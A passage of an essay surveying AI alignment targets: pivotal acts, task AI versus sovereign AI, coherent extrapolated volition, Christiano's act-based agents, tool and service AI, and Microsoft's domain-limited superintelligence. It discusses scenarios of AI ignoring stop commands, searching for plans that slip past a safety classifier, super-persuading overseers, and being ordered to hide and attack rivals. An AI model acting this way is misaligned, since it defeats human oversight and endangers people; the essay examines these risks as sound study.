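Because these writers expected time to be short, they wanted the first task to be a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and gives curing cancer as one example of an event that does not qualify.

The entry explains the difference with a deck of cards. Each card is a new AI or some other event, and the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. Dealing continues until an ace appears. A pivotal act might permanently prevent black aces from coming up, or raise the share of red aces from 10 percent to 90 percent. Curing cancer or halving extreme poverty would leave the deck unchanged, because the next developer would still have the same chips and published algorithms.

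In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that restricting oneself to some safe use of AI "will not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". Even people who care only about those alive today therefore have a reason to put poverty second, since a catastrophe would also kill everyone the first AI had lifted out of poverty. *Pivotal act* warns against arguments like the one that less poverty would make nations friendlier and so slow the AI race, because friendliness between nations has many other causes and one more contribution is unlikely to change the odds by much.

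A pivotal act makes it harder to keep the AI's powers small, though. Yudkowsky holds that no weak pivotal acts exist, because an AI powerful enough to stop every other AI project is not safe by default. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless engineers actively keep it stable. He said he would accept an AI that completed a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A much weaker AI could probably make a real contribution to reducing poverty, in small steps that people could check. If nobody had to worry about other developers, poverty relief would be the safer place to start.

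If governments removed the danger from other developers, humanitarian work would not have to, and people could judge a poverty programme by whether it reduces poverty safely. Yudkowsky's own framework partly allows for this, since Arbital counts a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal event. In 2022 he objected that powerful actors who all hold back only gain time, unless both hardware and software progress stop completely worldwide.

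A halt that strict would also prohibit a humanitarian AI if it were smarter than people. Anyone who relies on governments therefore needs either rules that stop dangerous projects but allow a supervised one, or a humanitarian AI weak enough to be permitted. Seth Herd (2024) described a version of the first option in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He hoped that the groups controlling the first AGIs would declare a global moratorium on further development, enforce it with their own systems, and share the benefits broadly so that other governments would agree to it. Poverty relief would then help sustain the moratorium, though Herd was not sure how likely this was.

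### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thought that a plan to stop all other AI projects would do harm long before anyone carried it out. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) considered a lab that intends to use AGI to shut down its competitors by force. The lab might hack into their computers, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run media campaigns against them or threaten them.

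Such a lab would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Critch predicted that other institutions would stop wanting to work with it, and that its staff would begin to distrust each other as the team grew and members left. If the lab obtained a powerful technology, it would be under pressure to use it before competitors could react. Those competitors would probably hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to get ahead.

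Critch agreed with advocates of a pivotal act that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one project's success would not protect anyone if the world let careless projects continue. But he denied that the first lab to build AGI must therefore stop the others itself. Before building AGI, he argued, the lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. He even wanted humanity to have the means to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he did not want AGI developers to plan and build them.

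One commenter replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People favour pivotal acts mostly because they don't expect to persuade the United Nations or anyone else to act, the commenter wrote, so their mistake, if any, is being too pessimistic about institutions. Critch's account of life inside such a lab was also a forecast, and he gave no example of a lab that had gone wrong in this way. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the idea.

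Critch's objection applies to some pivotal acts more than others. In one Arbital example, a task AI builds a device that scans human brains, and fifty researchers then run as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them about 190 years to work on alignment in a week. This would still alarm rival labs, but it requires no attack on anyone's property. The objection fits Yudkowsky's usual example of burning all GPUs much better. Yudkowsky says that he does not advocate that act and uses it only to show roughly how much power is necessary. He has a different act in mind but keeps it secret. This is unlikely to reassure other labs, because he says that act is also outside the range of politically acceptable ideas.

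Waiting for regulation is risky too. Herd expected the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders. He thought that if nobody used one to prevent others, more and more groups would own systems able to improve themselves, and sooner or later somebody would order one to hide, grow stronger and attack first. A commenter saw a tension in this, since if the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible too. Herd agreed that both would use the same abilities, but he worried that decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst actor would move first. He concluded that whoever controls the first AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky. If he is right, rivals will have reason for the fear Critch describes even if no lab announces such a plan.

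### Temptation at every use

Herd's scenario depends on the basic fact that a task AI does what its users tell it to. Yudkowsky, writing on Arbital, called the resulting moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of the design. A sovereign's makers face temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over other people, while a task AI's users face it for as long as they use the AI.

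A government that has used such an AI to halve extreme poverty still has the AI afterwards. The government might next ask it for a list of everyone who evades taxes, and later for a list of everyone likely to organise a protest. Both requests have a clear end and need limited effort, so the definition of a task does not exclude them.

Bensinger's answer, in the comments on Yudkowsky's document, followed MIRI's 2017 plan, in which people rely on task AI only until the acute risk period ends. He thought researchers running as fast software could then work out within a few years what should come next. Porter objected that somebody would still have to take over the world and run an interim regime with sole access to AGI, and that flawed humans would have to handle superintelligence for a long period without a deadly mistake. A shorter period would give them fewer occasions to misuse the AI but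 would not make each one less dangerous.

Limits on the AI's abilities would help more, if designers could achieve them. A dictator would gain little from a system that understood only tumours. But an AI that could reduce poverty across whole countries would have to understand economies, administrations and public opinion, and a dictator could use all of that.

A sovereign would not remove the temptation either, because its makers could still write their own preferences into it. They would have to do so only once, but the result might be impossible to undo. A commenter on Herd's essay opposed giving a superintelligence fixed values for this reason, and had more hope for an AI that takes instructions from something like a United Nations commission. No single ruler could then misuse the AI, but the commission's members would have to agree on every order. They would probably agree more easily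 on a poverty target than on a definition of the good of humanity, since United Nations members have agreed on poverty targets before, including those in the Millennium Development Goals.

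## The case for an open-ended mandate

A commission in charge of a task AI would have to choose a new task each time the AI finished one. People who favour an open-ended mandate think a long series of such choices is dangerous in itself. They want people to choose once, very carefully, how an AI should find out what is good for humanity, and leave the rest to the AI.

Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity because designers specify a way to find the right standard instead of writing it down. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, he argues that people don't know enough to write it down. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and people in every earlier age held moral beliefs that now look terrible. A superintelligence would probably be right more often than people are, so he thinks people should defer to its opinion whenever they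 can. His main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea of extrapolated volition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

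An AI with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as its goal would model the mind of everyone alive in enough detail to estimate what each person would want after learning more and thinking for longer. It would also consider how people wish to change. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the AI would not count the murder among the things he wants. The AI would also model how people influence each other, since nobody forms their views alone.

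Yudkowsky's later Arbital summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes hypothetical people who know everything the AI knows, can consider every argument as fast as it can, and know themselves perfectly. A Fred like this would differ from the real Fred much more than a Fred who had only looked inside the boxes.

The AI would then judge how far to trust each prediction, using three measures Yudkowsky proposed. "Spread" is how unpredictable a wish is. "Muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to Fred as he is today.

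Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly disagree. The AI would weigh the strength and clarity of wishes as well as their number, so a firm wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

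Where people's extrapolated wishes still conflict, the AI should leave the matter to them. Bostrom compares such people to cooks who disagree about the best dish but agree that food should not be poisonous. On poverty, nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would presumably include keeping children from starving, so the AI could act on that, but it might leave people to argue about how equal incomes should be. If the AI could not predict people's wishes well enough to act at all, it should suspend its work and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

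These rules were provisional. Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure mainly for finding out what procedure humanity would prefer. That might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI. Two days after writing his first version, he decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the starting procedure, because a system that requires compromise for every change can hardly ever stop requiring it. He kept both views in the published text, leaving open how the AI would initially handle conflict.

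In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers would have to check the AI before its final launch. They should first verify that it is much better than they are at judging whether such an AI works. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Until the final launch, the programmers could stop the project but not adjust the outcome to their taste. If the first attempt failed, they could try another starting point, such as an idealised person with a push toward altruism. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, because a team that looked through sixteen outcomes for one it liked would be choosing humanity's future itself.

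He saw that a present-day judge would probably be horrified by something in any future much better than the present. Most abolitionists in the America of 1800, for example, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was worth it. A judge who vetoes everything horrifying would therefore reject good futures, but making allowances for moral progress might lead the judge to approve a terrible one.

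### Values missing from the list

Yudkowsky's main argument against giving an AI a list of goals has two premises: that people care about far more things than anyone can list, and that a powerful AI will sacrifice whatever is not on its list when doing so improves its score. It follows that the AI will destroy things people care about, even if everything on the list is good.

Yudkowsky put this in terms of a utility function with many parts, using 245 as an illustrative number:

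$$U(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + \dots + U_{245}(x)$$

Suppose designers give the AI rough copies of the first ten parts, $V_1$ to $V_{10}$. The AI will make some mistakes because the copies are inexact, but the larger problem is that it gives no weight to $U_{11}$ through $U_{245}$. His example is an AI that takes away people's liberty to keep them from harm. Similarly, an AI that scored only income, health and schooling might move millions of villagers into dormitories beside factories and clinics. All three figures could improve while the villagers lost their land, their neighbours and any say in the matter. CEV avoids the list because it refers to people themselves, who would mind losing these things whether or not a programmer had thought of them.

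The argument for an open-ended mandate is strongest against giving a short list of goals to an AI that runs the world. Such a list does much less harm if the AI stops at a set point and cannot affect most of what the list omits. Those limits are hard to set for poverty relief, which affects where people live, what work they do and whom they depend on. The Millennium Development Goals also left out much that people valued.

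CEV also contains its own short list, the conditions under which the AI imagines people. Some people would try to make Fred wiser by sending him to church, others by sending him to an internet forum on rationality, and he might end up with quite different wishes depending on where he went. Yudkowsky replied that the choice should depend on Fred's own wishes about how to grow. But the AI first needs a method of finding those wishes, and Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting methods might lead to different results. He would be content with any method that produced a good world to live in.

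Another objection is that an AI that needs to know what humanity will want in a thousand years could wait and ask. Waiting would give a better answer than any prediction, but people would need protection in the meantime. Yudkowsky hoped that a rough extrapolation would be enough for "emergency first aid". The AI might, for example, be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on a proposal, without knowing what any individual would think. Rough predictions like this would support a mandate to prevent disasters much better than a mandate to decide how people should live.

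### Whose judgement the outcome depends on

Even a task AI that never misunderstands an order leaves its users in charge of every later choice. Wei Dai thought that alignment researchers paid too little attention to how badly those users might choose. His argument, often called the human-safety argument, goes roughly as follows:

1. A task AI brings about what its users ask for.
2. The long-run outcome therefore depends on how well they judge what to ask for, often with powers and in situations that nobody has had before.
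3. Human judgement may fail in such situations.
4. A task AI that works perfectly could therefore still lead to disaster.

The third step needs the most support. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai compares people with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on "adversarial examples", inputs designed to fool them. He sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. AI might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, offer them options as hard to resist as an addictive game, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. All of this could happen even if the AI was sincerely trying to help and its users meant well, so the problem is wider than the moral hazard of owning a powerful tool.

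Suppose a government asks its AI for the best policy on family size in poor regions and the reasons for it. If the AI searches for reasons the ministers will find convincing, it may be able to convince them of nearly anything. They could not easily tell that this had happened, because they would feel they finally understood the issue.

Bad users make the problem worse. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 15*, the science writer Clay Farris Naff pointed to rulers from Henry VIII to Stalin and said people like them are far from rare. He took this as a reason to give an AI some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command. A sovereign would have much more autonomy. *The tree of AI alignment on Arbital* describes an AI that neither needs nor accepts further direction as the hardest kind of Friendly AI to build, but the one with the least moral hazard.

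Wei Dai's worry also applies to CEV, however, because CEV starts from the same people. If human values give nearly random answers in strange circumstances, an AI that imagines people with vast knowledge and much faster minds may get nearly random answers too. Nobody could see that anything had gone wrong, because this would happen inside the AI's calculations. Yudkowsky's measure of distance offers some protection, since the AI would hesitate to act on wishes that present-day people could not understand. But a false argument can be easy to understand, so a wish based on one could have a short distance and the AI might not hesitate to act on it.

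Defenders of task AI can also reply that careful people might use it only for a single pivotal act. They would then have fewer chances to choose badly, though they would still need the wisdom to make that one choice well. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* suggests making an AI-assisted humanity wiser, either through better governance or by preparing AIs to reason well about difficult philosophical questions. An AI that reasoned well about such questions could advise the users of a task AI and warn them about mistakes that seem persuasive, without having a mandate itself. Wei Dai's argument is therefore a strong reason not to rely on obedience alone, but a weaker reason to choose a sovereign.

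### Bostrom's comparison of genies and sovereigns

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a genie's safety advantage over a sovereign is smaller than its supporters assume. A superintelligent genie that took commands literally might kill its user and everyone else the first time someone used it, so a safe genie would have to understand what people mean and be motivated to act on that. Such a genie would already be close to a sovereign, since it could predict the next command without waiting for it.

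Bostrom thinks the genie's most obvious advantage, that its user can tell it to stop, is largely illusory. The command can work if the genie has merely misunderstood an order. But if carrying out the order has become a final goal, something the genie pursues for its own sake, it will ignore the command just as a badly designed sovereign would.

Asking the AI to describe its plan in advance may not help much either. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 15* that the AI would have to summarise a very complicated future, so it would need to know which details might upset people. An AI that does not know where it is wrong about their values may leave out the detail that ruins the plan. An AI that waited for approval of every decision might also lose out to less supervised competitors.

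Bostrom left open whether oracles, genies or sovereigns are safest. He would rank oracles safest and sovereigns last if all that mattered were the precautions designers can use, but he thought other considerations might change that order. A genie gives enormous power to its owner, whereas designers could build a sovereign that favours nobody and resists attempts to corrupt it. He also suggested that it may be unwise to give an AI any final goal, such as obeying individual commands, that differs even slightly from the outcome people ultimately want. He described the genie as a compromise that might combine the disadvantages of the other two.

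Bostrom's comparison is most convincing for a superintelligent genie that will accept any command. An AI that only looks for cancer drugs needs a small part of the understanding that a sovereign would need, and its users can examine one drug before they ask for another. The stop button is more useful than he allows if most failures are ordinary misunderstandings, as they probably would be in a weaker system. His argument is stronger for an AI that could reduce poverty across whole countries, because such an AI would have to understand much of human life and could do a great deal before anyone pressed the button.

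### Mistakes that nobody could correct

A mistake in a mandate could last forever through value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it. Supporters of CEV worry about lock-in too, and see it as a reason not to write moral rules directly into an AI. Bostrom notes that even hedonism, the simple theory that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, leaves many questions open. For instance, a hedonist must decide whether two identical copies of a happy brain count twice, and how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous pleasure. A programmer who held the correct theory might still ruin the future by getting one of these answers wrong.

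CEV is meant to leave room for moral growth by having the AI follow what people would come to believe, rather than what they believe now. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to change course as soon as it predicted that people would later be horrified. But the AI would make that prediction with the same method that people worried was faulty. If the method wrongly predicted that people would be content, the AI would have no reason to change course.

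The method might also work perfectly and show that most people are not very nice. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 percent of humanity cares about fairness. The other 80 percent might then let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or might remove the fair-minded minority from the extrapolation altogether. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and that fixing the result in advance would make a mockery of humanity's choice. His only safeguard was the Last Judge. Anyone who thinks a ban on torture should not depend on a prediction of what other people would want has good reason to find this inadequate.

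He rejected giving each person a separate extrapolation, although it would protect minorities better. He argued that a collective system could later decide to give everyone independence, whereas independent individuals might have no way to go back. The programmers would also have had to set the rules between individuals correctly for all time.

Bostrom lists the need to get everything right the first time as a disadvantage of a sovereign, though he adds that it may also apply, to a lesser extent, to the other types of AI. Arbital recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets. Yudkowsky has no such confidence in anyone's ability to do this at present, so his proposal does not support building a sovereign soon.

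Deep disagreement about what is good creates a further problem. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who would never agree on a law about girls' schooling but might both accept CEV. Each expects that people who knew more and thought more clearly would come to share their view. At least one of them must be mistaken, so their agreement could end as soon as they saw the result. The Last Judge's one-word answer might help preserve the agreement, because the public would learn only whether the plan could go ahead. But the public would then be accepting an outcome it had not seen.

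Even if everyone's extrapolated wishes converged, they might converge on something false. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection gave people moral beliefs that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that this causes trouble for both stating and solving the alignment problem, and they favour a parliamentary approach. In a moral parliament, which Bostrom proposed in 2009, delegates for rival moral theories negotiate over what to do. A parliament would probably prevent one mistaken theory from deciding everything, but somebody would have to decide how many delegates each theory gets.

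### Who could issue the mandate

Yudkowsky believed that the programmers of such an AI deserved no more influence over the future than anyone else. To test his plan, CEV, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present beliefs and to include all of humanity in the extrapolation, so he thought he should do the same. This is a good argument that CEV treats people fairly, but it does not give a group of programmers the right to launch it. In 2025, Wei Dai objected that most people would not have trusted MIRI with so much power had they known of its plan. That objection applies even if the group keeps nothing for itself.

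*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) lists properties that governance should have during a transition to superintelligence, but does not specify who would have the authority to issue a mandate. The table applies six of these properties to CEV as launched by a small team.

| Criterion | What it requires | How CEV would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Universal benefit | Everyone alive gets some share of the gains, since everyone bears the risk | Well, if the AI counts everyone's wishes and the majority does not exclude anyone |
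| Epsilon-magnanimity | Worthwhile aims get support if they cost only a tiny fraction of all resources | Well, under the same condition |
| Continuity | Institutions stay stable, and wealth and power do not shift more than necessary | Unclear, since the AI might replace any institution |
| Wisdom | Decision-makers get the most important things roughly right and can change their minds | Depends entirely on whether the extrapolation works |
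| Speed | The world can act quickly, or can slow events down | Well, since the AI can act without negotiations |
| Adaptability | Rules and norms can change to suit new circumstances | Well, since the AI can rewrite its own procedure |

Epsilon-magnanimity, or at least slight concern for others, matters most for poverty. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 5 percent of world output could pay everyone on Earth 40,000 dollars a year once the economy had grown to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size. An AI with an open-ended mandate would then not need to know very precisely how generous to be. It would end extreme poverty even if it cared about poor people only slightly, but might do nothing for them if it did not care at all.

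The same paper names legitimacy, consent, political participation and accountability as principles that advanced AI could undermine. It describes a hypothetical "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If a sovereign had this ability, people's approval of its mandate would mean very little. The paper suggests counting consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal.

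Bostrom and colleagues also ask why political participation is valuable. Two reasons are that voters contribute information and that voting gets their interests taken into account. A superintelligence might achieve both without an election by predicting what people want. A supporter of CEV could say that an accurate prediction of everyone's considered wishes is fairer than any real vote. But people could not check the prediction the way they can count votes, or remove a sovereign that no longer accepts direction the way they can vote out a government. CEV might therefore serve people's interests better than any government has and still give them no way to hold it to account.

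### Mandates that end or that people can withdraw

Yudkowsky saw CEV as a temporary arrangement that would give people time to grow up. As they became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their extrapolated wishes, until they could settle matters by direct vote. The weakness of this plan is that the AI itself would judge when people were ready.

People could instead set the limits themselves. Suppose the United Nations gave an AI a five-year mandate to improve human welfare in whatever way it thought best. The mandate would be limited in time but not in subject or method, so it would fall between a task and a full open-ended mandate. An end date would reduce the danger of lock-in only if people could reverse what the AI did in those five years. If the AI had replaced the world's farms and tax offices with systems that nobody else could run, people would have little choice but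 to extend the mandate.

The mandate could lapse unless the members voted to renew it. This would put the burden on those who want the AI to continue, but the members would be weighing the AI's own achievements and arguments. So they would need advisers independent of the AI, much like those Bostrom and colleagues recommend for consent.

The members could also keep the right to withdraw the mandate at any time. Bostrom's point about the stop button applies to this right too, since an AI whose final goal had gone wrong would ignore the withdrawal, just as it would ignore an end date. A revocable mandate therefore works only if the AI accepts correction, as a task AI must. It also brings back some of the temptation that a sovereign is supposed to remove, because anyone who can switch off the AI can threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's rule for the period before launch suggests limiting this temptation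 by letting the members end the mandate but never redirect it. A faction that captured the vote could then stop the AI's work but could not turn the AI against the faction's enemies.

MIRI's 2017 plan postponed the mandate until a limited AI had ended the acute risk period and people had taken their time to deliberate. This answers the objection about authority better than a quick launch of CEV, because the public could take part in the decision. It also fits the speed criterion of Bostrom and colleagues, which a world can meet by slowing events enough for ordinary decision-making to keep up. Humanitarian tasks could go ahead in the meantime. But users of the limited AI would be tempted to misuse it throughout that time, and citizens who relied on AI systems to help them deliberate could still accept the persuasive but mistaken arguments that Wei Dai worries about.

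## The case for assistants, services and limited domains

A task AI and a sovereign each pursue a goal, and either may be far more capable than the people who set the goal. Some researchers and companies would avoid building both. They propose instead assistants that choose one action at a time, collections of separate services, or systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as medicine.

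### An assistant that predicts its instructions

Christiano proposes an act-based agent, which chooses each action by predicting what its user would approve of. It has no long-term goal of its own. If a minister asked it to help with poverty, it would work out what the minister would want it to do that morning, perhaps check a budget or draft a letter, rather than search for the plan that leaves the fewest people poor in 2040. It would plan for the long term only if it predicted that the minister would want it to, as a sensible minister would.

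Under Arbital's entry on task AI, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to work out how an act-based agent differs from a genie. Yudkowsky's genie receives a short-term objective from people who have done the long-range forecasting themselves. Christiano replied that an act-based agent gets the same objective by predicting what those people would say if it asked them. He thought the genie's only advantage was that it made no errors in predicting people, and that this came with a large disadvantage. A person answering a medium-term question may need help from other AIs, which will have questions of their own, and if every question raises ten more, there will be a thousand at the third level down.

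Christiano described a "pseudo-genie" to show that people could leave most of these questions to the AI. The pseudo-genie is a modified copy of any genie that behaves safely when people answer its questions. Whenever the original would consult a person, the copy does so only with some small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the answer and acts as if the person had given it. If a genie working on cancer would ask its doctors 10,000 questions, a pseudo-genie with a 1 percent chance of asking each one would ask about 100 and predict the answers to the rest. The real answers would also give the doctors some idea of how good the predictions were.

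His weak claim about this design is that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. This is true almost by construction, but no predictor is always accurate. His strong claim is that if the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if its prediction is obviously and badly wrong.

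Christiano supported the strong claim by considering the consequences of an AI's errors. He most feared failures in which an AI skilfully pursues an alien goal. An AI that slightly misjudges its user does something the user didn't quite want, which is regrettable but usually harmless. It would have to make a gross mistake to predict that the user would give an order that leads to the user's own death. He also suggested training a classifier to flag any instruction that the user had even a 1 percent chance of objecting to vigorously, though he warned that this might fail if the AI searched for plans that got past the classifier. He set aside the difficulty that an AI might make wildly wrong predictions if it believed it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the user.

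Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, as long as nothing else changed when the person stepped back. But the person might lose context, because someone whom the AI consults only on the hundredth question hasn't seen the 99 that they would otherwise have answered and had in mind.

He had more serious doubts about the strong claim, because a prediction can be reasonable on the evidence and still look absurd to a human. In his example, a person can look into ten barrels and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI then predicts "red" for the tenth, which is reasonable given its data, but looks like an obvious blunder to the person, who can see that the barrel holds white balls.

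Small omissions can also add up. Suppose there is a warning that a person would give at least once in 100 rounds of instructions. In any single round the likeliest prediction is that the person will not give it, so an AI that always acts on the likeliest answer never receives the warning. The AI could instead draw its answers at random according to their probabilities. But if the warning has an independent 1 percent chance in each round, the probability that it never comes up is still

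$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would know by the hundredth round that the warning was overdue. Yudkowsky thought a system with patchy knowledge of people might not know this. He also worried about a gradual decline over a million rounds, with no final round at which anyone would notice.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that Christiano seemed to have assumed the hardest part was already solved. An AI that did powerful work and never killed anyone unless it made a factual error would already solve the problem of Friendly AI in principle. An AI that seeks approval might correctly predict that its user will approve a plan that kills the user, because its search had found a rare case in which the user approves something extreme by mistake. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build a cautious genie that could make a burrito, avoid needless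 effects and report any large ones it expected, because it wouldn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society.

Christiano answered that his claim was narrower. He had assumed a safe genie, argued only that it could then manage with much less human help, and called this one step of ten in his approach. They nearly agreed on that step, but Yudkowsky insisted that the predictions must be accurate, which might take a molecular-level examination of a programmer's brain. He also noted that simulating people in such detail might create minds that could suffer.

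The pseudo-genie saves human labour once somebody has a safe genie, but it doesn't provide the safe genie. It also predicts only its user's answers, so if a ministry used one to run a poverty programme, poor people's wishes would count only as far as the ministry cared about them.

### Tools and services before general agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested a simpler alternative in 2012, in a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute. He proposed building AI as a "tool" that works out which action would best serve some purpose, shows the result with its reasoning and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. His example was Google Maps, which finds a route but doesn't drive the car. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky thought very advanced AI could work as a tool, and that people could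 use it to test a goal safely before giving that goal to an agent.

Yudkowsky replied that a route is easy to check, whereas a plan for a whole economy has too many consequences to display. A tool would therefore have the same problem as a genie that must describe its plan in advance.

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service delivers a bounded result, such as a translation or a protein design, using bounded resources and time. Together the services could do whatever people wanted, with no single agent doing everything. They could also develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any AI rewriting itself. Wei Dai left Drexler's account out of a comparison of safety plans because it was so broad that he found it hard to picture clearly as a route to success.

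General agents have since made both proposals partly out of date. Karnofsky's description of a tool fits a chatbot that gives advice, but companies now also sell agents that do the work, like OpenAI's Dots, and customers often want the job done more than they want advice. Drexler's account has held up better, since many agents take bounded assignments and help write new software. But a few general models now underlie many different products, so the limits often come from the assignment and the permissions rather than from what the system can do. A service built on a general model may therefore be able to do much more than its customers ask for.

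### Superintelligence for one field at a time

Microsoft's AI division has declared limited AI its aim. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), announced a new research team in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. By "humanist superintelligence" he means systems far more capable than people that address particular problems, mostly within one field, and have restricted autonomy. He rejected an "unbounded and unlimited entity" because nobody he had met could tell him how to guarantee its safety. He argued that if an AI kept improving itself, people would have to contain and align it forever, and every laboratory, company and government would have to take part. He expected a series of focused systems to pose less severe problems.

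His leading example is medicine. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, and at lower cost. This is good evidence that a system aimed at one job can outperform experts at it, though the test covered only diagnosis and not treatment.

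The system is also less narrow than its task. *Microsoft takes step toward 'medical superintelligence'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that it combines several AI models, including the general-purpose models GPT, from OpenAI, and Gemini, from Google. Suleyman's other leading applications were clean energy and a personal AI companion for everyone who wants one. The companion would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, so it can hardly be limited to one field.

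Microsoft's work since then has been broader than "domain specific" suggests. In June 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven models, including one for reasoning and another for agentic coding. Suleyman expected the computing power used to train frontier models to grow a thousandfold in three years. The keynote *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026) cited the reasoning model's score of 97 percent on a mathematics competition as a measure of its "general-purpose reasoning abilities".

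Microsoft now often starts with a general model and specialises it. A customer can train the model in a simulated workplace, where it practises the customer's tasks and improves by trial and error. Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that the team is building Microsoft's own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries.

Suleyman had written only that humanist systems "tend towards" one domain, which left room for broader ones. In 2026 he wrote that they "must remain tools", meaning they should serve human goals under human oversight. Karnofsky defined tools more strictly, as systems that do not act at all. An agent that does a company's accounts and lets people switch it off is a tool by Suleyman's definition but not by Karnofsky's. Microsoft has therefore kept its commitment to human control while loosening the limits on what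 its AI can do.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. The code would require them never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is 37 pages long and will guide development from 2027. These requirements are sensible, but Microsoft still has to train models that meet them. Two months later, Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability while Microsoft was racing to the frontier and adding agents to Windows 11, as reported in *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026).

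A health model that Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, is closer to the original plan. The clinic will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals. Other organisations will get access only after validation. Mayo Clinic argues that health care needs deep clinical context, an understanding of how patients change over time, and testing in real use. Suleyman expects the model to surpass today's general-purpose systems in clinical reasoning, but this was a design goal when the partners announced the model, and they had no results to report.

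### Limits set by law and goals set by more people

Suleyman's limits last only as long as Microsoft chooses to keep them, whereas the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to impose limits on everyone. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. He would permit powerful "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these three properties, and expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education.

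Aguirre wants governments to measure and cap the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Safeguards built into the chips could help enforce the caps, and he thinks verification is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would also face strict liability, which means they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability, and rules would become stricter as risks increased.

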